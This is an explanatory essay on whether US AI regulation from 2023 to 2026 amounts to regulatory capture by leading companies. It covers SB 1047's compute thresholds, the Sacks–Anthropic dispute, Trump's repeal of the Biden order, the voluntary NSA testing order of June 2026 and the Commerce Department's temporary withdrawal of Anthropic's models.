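OpenAI provided the best evidence for the charge. On 16 May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI development above a certain scale and could revoke licences. OpenAI had the best model at the time. Andreessen published his essay three weeks later, so his suspicion of a cartel had a recent and specific cause. Altman also said that the rules should not slow down small companies and open-source projects, but that would depend on where the agency set the threshold.

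There are also general reasons to expect capture in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three features that make an industry prone to it: rapid change, companies that know much more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. It adds that lawmakers who know they are ignorant turn for advice to the dominant companies, which have an interest in the answer. Capture can therefore happen without bribery, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also notes. That paper gives a further reason to worry about a central AI regulator, unrelated to AI incumbents: teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies may press it to protect them from AI. This seems a stronger objection than Andreessen's, because these groups are numerous and well organised and have livelihoods to defend.

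In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied industry influence on AI policy in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They held 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts in government, universities and think tanks, and contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They counted industry influence as capture only if it led to a policy that harmed the public interest. In 15 of the interviews, experts said that companies were influencing which problems and solutions policymakers considered, and in 13 they mentioned lobbying and similar advocacy.

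This supports the second step of the argument, that companies help shape the rules, but most of the experts feared the opposite result, that capture would make the rules too weak or prevent them altogether. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors. In one, an economist said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. In another, the expert said that AI companies weren't yet trying to build such barriers because they hadn't yet turned their products into successful businesses, a reason that no longer applies. In the third, a former congressional staffer came closer to Andreessen's view, suggesting that large companies might want their existing practices written into law so that competitors had to match them.

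Most of those interviewed did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. The sample was small, and the findings are opinions given before the main fight over SB 1047. Still, the interviewees watched the lobbying closely and had no jobs at AI companies to protect.

Wei and colleagues also found some support for Cruz's story about former employees. Companies help to pay for technical staff in government, and several experts worried about people moving between industry and government. But one former staffer thought more technical expertise made congressional offices less likely to propose extreme regulation. One expert cited a16z itself as an example of influence through donations. The firm had announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views, and the expert said many elected officials took this to mean that it opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI.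 If capture includes industry pressure for weak rules, a16z was attempting it too.

### Evidence against capture

SB 1047 was a fair test of the theory, because incumbents who wanted safety rules to keep rivals out should have supported the strictest AI bill in the country. Three of the leading developers, OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed it, as did a16z. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic, the fourth, asked for amendments in July and, after legislators made many of them, wrote to the governor in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk backed the bill, but his company xAI was then a latecomer.

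The incumbents may well have been holding out for a weaker federal law that would override the states. But that would be the kind of capture most of the experts feared, and startups would benefit from weak rules too.

The bill also spared small firms, because its final version covered a new model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Open-source developers worried that they could not shut down copies of a model that other people had already downloaded, and legislators limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Developers still faced some uncertainty about their liability for what others did with a published model, and this was probably the best objection to the bill on competition grounds. But the open-source developer with the most at stake was Meta, one of the largest technology companies in the world, so rules that burden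 open source don't necessarily favour incumbents.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shows how high the line was. Meta released this model on 23 July 2024, a week after the a16z endorsement, and let anyone download it. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). Llama had 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

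6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is 38 per cent of 10^26, the computing threshold in both the Biden order and SB 1047. The leading open model of the day therefore fell below the threshold, even though its developer could have paid almost any compliance bill. Neither measure was yet a threat to a startup with far less computing power.

### The trouble with a fixed line

A threshold high enough to spare small firms can also miss the models it was meant for. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter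 there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded the threshold, since the statement covered only most models.

If the Biden order's threshold had still applied in 2026, Anthropic could have released several of its best models without reporting on them. A threshold too high to cover some leading models is a serious fault in a safety rule, but it is the opposite of the accelerationists' charge that the rule would crush startups.

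The accelerationists' argument applies again if the computing threshold is lowered. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He had a point about the threshold, since Llama 3.1 was already well above it in 2024. Legislators can avoid much of the problem by also setting a minimum for revenue or spending, and by raising the threshold as computing gets cheaper.

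The bill's origin also fits the second step of the capture argument. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company had turned its proposals into legal text because policymakers wanted to see them in that form, and had shared the draft with a few congressional offices. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive. Not all the critics feared too much regulation. Mowshowitz, who often writes about the risks of AI, objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that Anthropic seemed content with a compromise he could not accept.

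### Why a motive to profit doesn't settle the risk

If a chief executive would warn that AI is dangerous whether or not it was, because the warning is good for business, then the warning is not evidence of either danger or safety. Judging the danger requires other evidence, such as test results or the views of people with nothing to gain. Similarly, Yandle's bootleggers made money from Sunday closing, but nobody could tell from their profits whether drink was harming families.

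Andreessen conceded that it was not enough to "impugn their motives", and that Bootleggers can exploit Baptists who are right, though he later called the believers a cult and questioned their motives himself. On the risk itself, he argued that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. But a system doesn't have to be alive to do serious damage while pursuing an objective that its developers specified badly.

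The same test applies to him, since investors in AI startups make money if governments leave AI alone. That doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Motives are a good reason to check who wrote a rule and whom it exempts, but they can't replace an estimate of the risk.

### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025, Sacks, by then Trump's White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which said that people should be afraid of what AI was becoming. Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging startups.

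Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered in a public statement a week later that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers. This misses part of the charge, because startups that train competing models are rivals, and a company might well want many customers and few rivals. His better reply was that Anthropic had supported SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. A new rival could therefore grow to a considerable size before those requirements applied to it, while Anthropic had to meet them from the start.

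## What did the Republican platform promise on AI, and what became of the promise?

Trump repealed the Biden order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as he had promised. For more than a year, his AI policy consisted mostly of removing rules. In June 2026, he signed an order inviting companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Ten days later, his Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to switch off two of its most powerful models.

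### Two sentences in the platform

The Republican Party (2024) gave AI two sentences in its platform of 8 July. It promised to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order", which it said "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". In place of the order, it supported "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The two sentences appear in the chapter on the economy, between cryptocurrency and space. None of the twenty headline promises at the front of the platform concerns AI.

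The party's executive committee voted for the platform on 8 July and convention delegates adopted it a week later, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. TIME mistakenly gave the date as 8 June. The party didn't explain which of Biden's ideas were left-wing or what policies would follow from "human flourishing". Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024) reports that the Republican National Committee provided no further information when asked.

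Trump had made the promise seven months earlier, so the July endorsements can't have caused it. At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on 2 December 2023 (Barton 2023, *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids*), he said he would cancel Biden's AI order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans "on day one" (Washington Examiner, *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*). His stated concern was censorship rather than startups, and he claimed that Biden's homeland security secretary had used AI to suppress political speech. The order barely touched that subject. The closest provision Defense One found was a push for watermarks and standards for AI-generated content.

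Andreessen and Horowitz also treated the promise as already made. On their podcast, Andreessen read the plank aloud and said they had "confirmed all this" with Trump over dinner. In the transcript that Techdirt published, Horowitz replied, "That sounds like a good plan to me!"

### What Trump feared about AI

In February 2024, between the Iowa rally and the platform, Trump said AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there." The Hill reported that a Fox Business host had asked him about digital currencies and that he brought up AI himself, citing a faked video in which he appeared to endorse a product. That June, he told the YouTuber Logan Paul that a fake could start a nuclear war, but that AI was going to happen anyway and America had to lead China, according to *Trump is betting his presidency on AI* (Smith, 2025). On the same podcast, he said "tech guys" in California had given him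 $12 million.

These remarks are consistent with the promise to repeal Biden's order, since someone can fear faked videos without wanting AI companies to report their safety tests. But Biden had also used the order to call for tools to identify AI-generated images, one of the few federal efforts against the danger Trump kept describing.

### The draft order of July 2024

Some of Trump's allies were already writing a replacement. A week after the party released its platform, The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024) described a draft executive order with a section headed "Make America First in AI". It included:

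- a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology
- an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations"
- "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries

An unnamed source told the Post that employees of the America First Policy Institute had worked on the draft. Larry Kudlow, Trump's former chief economic adviser, and other officials from Trump's first term led the non-profit. Its spokeswoman said the draft wasn't the institute's official position and was one of thousands of ideas it received. The campaign sent the Post a link to a 2023 blog post saying that no policy was official unless it came from Trump or an authorised member of his team.

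The Post pointed out that more military spending on AI would probably benefit Anduril, Palantir and Scale, technology companies with Pentagon contracts whose executives had ties to the Republicans. Despite the idea of letting industry run the evaluations, Trump put an intelligence agency in charge of deciding which models to cover when he set up a testing system in 2026.

### Reactions to the promise

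Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, blamed Biden for provoking the Republicans. In a statement to Nextgov/FCW, carried by Defense One, he said that Biden had claimed too much authority through a "massive 110-page executive order" and had derailed bipartisan work on legislation. In a second statement, reproduced in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he objected to making AI law "by executive decree". His objection to this method also applies to Trump, who went on to make AI policy largely by executive order.

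Most of the experts TIME quoted were alarmed. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said that scrapping the order would feel like "going back to ground zero". She also objected to replacing the more established language of human rights and civil liberties with "human flourishing". Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order in Biden's White House, summed up Trump's message on AI as "You're on your own". Carl Szabo of NetChoice, which represents Google, Meta and Amazon among others, welcomed the prospect of repeal and said the order burdened small businesses. His position counts somewhat against the theory that incumbents wanted Biden's rules to keep small businesses out.

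Others disagreed about how much a repeal would change. An unnamed source at a technology trade association told Defense One that the effect would probably be "inconsequential", apart from ending the reporting duty, because agencies had already completed much of the work. Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures thought the reporting was what mattered, because the government needed the information to design good laws later. TIME noted that most leading AI companies had agreed at a summit in Seoul that May to share safety information voluntarily, so a repeal wouldn't necessarily stop the sharing at once.

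The Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's non-profit, argued that AI safety should remain bipartisan. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #39* pointed out that Trump had restricted exports of advanced chip technology to China in 2020 and that Biden had extended the restrictions. It also cited a new poll by the AI Policy Institute. According to TIME, 75 per cent of Republicans and the same share of Democrats preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first.

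The poll is weak evidence about the repeal, because few people would choose recklessness over care and the quoted question didn't mention the order. An Ipsos poll from autumn 2023 is more useful. Defense One reports that over 70 per cent of both parties' supporters backed many of the order's initiatives, including standards and tests for AI safety. Republican voters apparently liked much of what their party promised to abolish. But the issue probably decided few of their votes, since Fortune (2024) noted that AI wasn't yet a top concern for voters.

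### The repeal and what survived it

Trump revoked the Biden order and dozens of other measures through a document called "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to Hughes (2025). The revocation ended the duty to report safety tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale and a supporter of the new administration's approach, said the old order "had a lot in it" but declined to name anything harmful.

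On 23 January Trump signed a replacement order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Fortune (2025) noted that it repeated the platform's phrase "human flourishing". Eric Gastfriend, who ran the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the order a "placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy. He said agencies had already frozen their work on Biden's AI policies.

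Some of Biden's work survived. Trump at first kept a measure to make federal land available for data centres, which Michigan Public covered in *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies* (2025). The Commerce Department also kept the AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration had set up to test models, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The government still had specialists who could examine a model. Under the AI Action Plan, the administration's fuller strategy of July 2025, the centre was to help lead a new body for sharing information about AI threats, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

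By late 2025, state laws were the rules that most worried the industry. In December Trump signed an order against them, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In its opening, he said he had revoked "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration had to go through the courts and Congress. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In March 2026 the administration sent Congress a proposal to override state AI laws, but Congress had not passed it by June, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*. Meanwhile, California and New York passed laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models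 of their time.

Several of Trump's allies from July 2024 held office during this period. Vance was vice-president. David Sacks, an investor who had hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home, became the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. Musk took charge of cutting government costs, GZERO Media reports, and left in May 2025. Sacks was no longer AI czar by May 2026, when the administration's largest dispute over AI peaked.

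### The order of June 2026

By then some AI models could find unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. Officials drafted an executive order that would let the government examine such models for up to 90 days before their wider release. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May, and the White House had invited leading AI executives to the Oval Office for the signing, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

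Trump called it off hours beforehand. He said he didn't like "certain aspects" of the order, and he had reportedly just had calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He said he worried that the policy might make America lose its technological lead.

He signed a revised version in private on 2 June. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, compared the two texts and found two notable differences. The 90 days had been cut to 30, and the Commerce Secretary had been added to the officials to consult. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director who had been Vance's counsel, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war". Cooksey was right that the system itself had barely changed, but the shorter period was still a substantial concession to companies that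 release new models several times a year.

In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the system works as follows:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
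2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to help the operators of critical infrastructure fix their weaknesses before attackers get similar tools.

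Several reports, including PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), placed the 30 days before public release. The order's text places them before release to the trusted partners, so the public might wait considerably longer. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

| | Biden order, October 2023 | Trump order, June 2026 |
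|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Mandatory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | A classified level of hacking ability, set by the government |
| Main dangers | Biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| What the company shares | Training plans, ownership and protection of the weights, results of its own safety tests | Access to the model |
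| Who tests | The company, which reports the results | Federal agencies, with the NSA's director deciding which models are covered |
| Government's part in release | None | Helps choose the first outside users |

Trump's order imposed a lighter legal burden than Biden's because companies could refuse to take part. Unlike Biden's, though, it asked participating companies to hand over their models, not just reports about them, and to accept the government's help in choosing the models' first users.

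The 2026 trigger is better in that it measures what a model can do, so it could catch a dangerous model that took relatively little computing power to train, which Biden's threshold would have missed. But it covers only hacking, and because the test is classified, a developer can't work out in advance whether a model will qualify. Under Biden's order, anyone could work that out by calculating the computing power needed to train the model.

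Critics doubted that the system would stay voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers couldn't opt out of the NSA's assessments and might not hear the results. It quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who said that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all". The label imposed no duty by itself, but the law firm Skadden wrote in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models, saying that such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

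Collin Hogue-Spears, of the software security company Black Duck, told SecureWorld that voluntary review was the most a president could impose without Congress. He saw no obvious basis in existing law for forcing companies to submit their models. Within days, the Commerce Department found another way to control them.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before it gave any foreign national access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule applied even inside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mythos was for selected users, while Fable had the same underlying abilities with more safeguards and was for general use. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

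According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had told officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had exposed only minor, known weaknesses that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that nobody could release a new frontier model if the government applied this standard to everyone. It supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but only through a clear and fair process set out in law.

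Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, and the government didn't publish its evidence. The legal objections are easier to assess. Mayer Brown, a law firm, found that the department had never before treated access to an AI model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

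Trump's promise not to require licences didn't prevent any of this, because it applied only to the section of the June order on frontier models, and the Commerce Department was acting under export law.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 trusted American organisations. The same day, OpenAI said it was releasing its new model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The department relaxed its controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities future frontier models to test before release. Trump had made this kind of early access voluntary four weeks earlier, and Anthropic agreed to it after losing the use of its best models for eighteen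 days.

The restrictions affected the newest models of two companies for a few weeks, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so Techdirt's headline that Trump was "shutting down AI" is an exaggeration. But Techdirt was right that Trump had gone further than Biden, who never stopped a company from releasing a model. It quotes Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's AI policy, as saying that the voluntary programme had become a licensing system in practice and that "nobody knows what the requirements are". The technology analyst Evans (2026) also complained of officials "banning and unbanning products with no process or transparency".

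Trump's change of course is partly defensible. Horowitz had said in July 2024 that government should regulate problems once they appeared, and by 2026 AI models could break into computer systems, which would justify some new rules. But it doesn't justify a system in which companies can't find out the rules and officials help pick the first customers. That system is much closer to the cartel Andreessen had warned of than anything in the Biden order.

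### A framework nobody published

Trump had given officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. They finished at about that time, and on 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House invited industry partners to discuss it the next day. Five weeks later the White House still had not released the text, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September.

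An account quoted by Techdirt in August cites a report that the framework exempts open models. That would spare many of the small developers the accelerationists wanted to protect, but it would also leave out the models hardest to control after release. Startups with closed models were not exempt, and they didn't know which models the framework covered or how the government would test them. Some critics argued that this secrecy gave larger companies an advantage.
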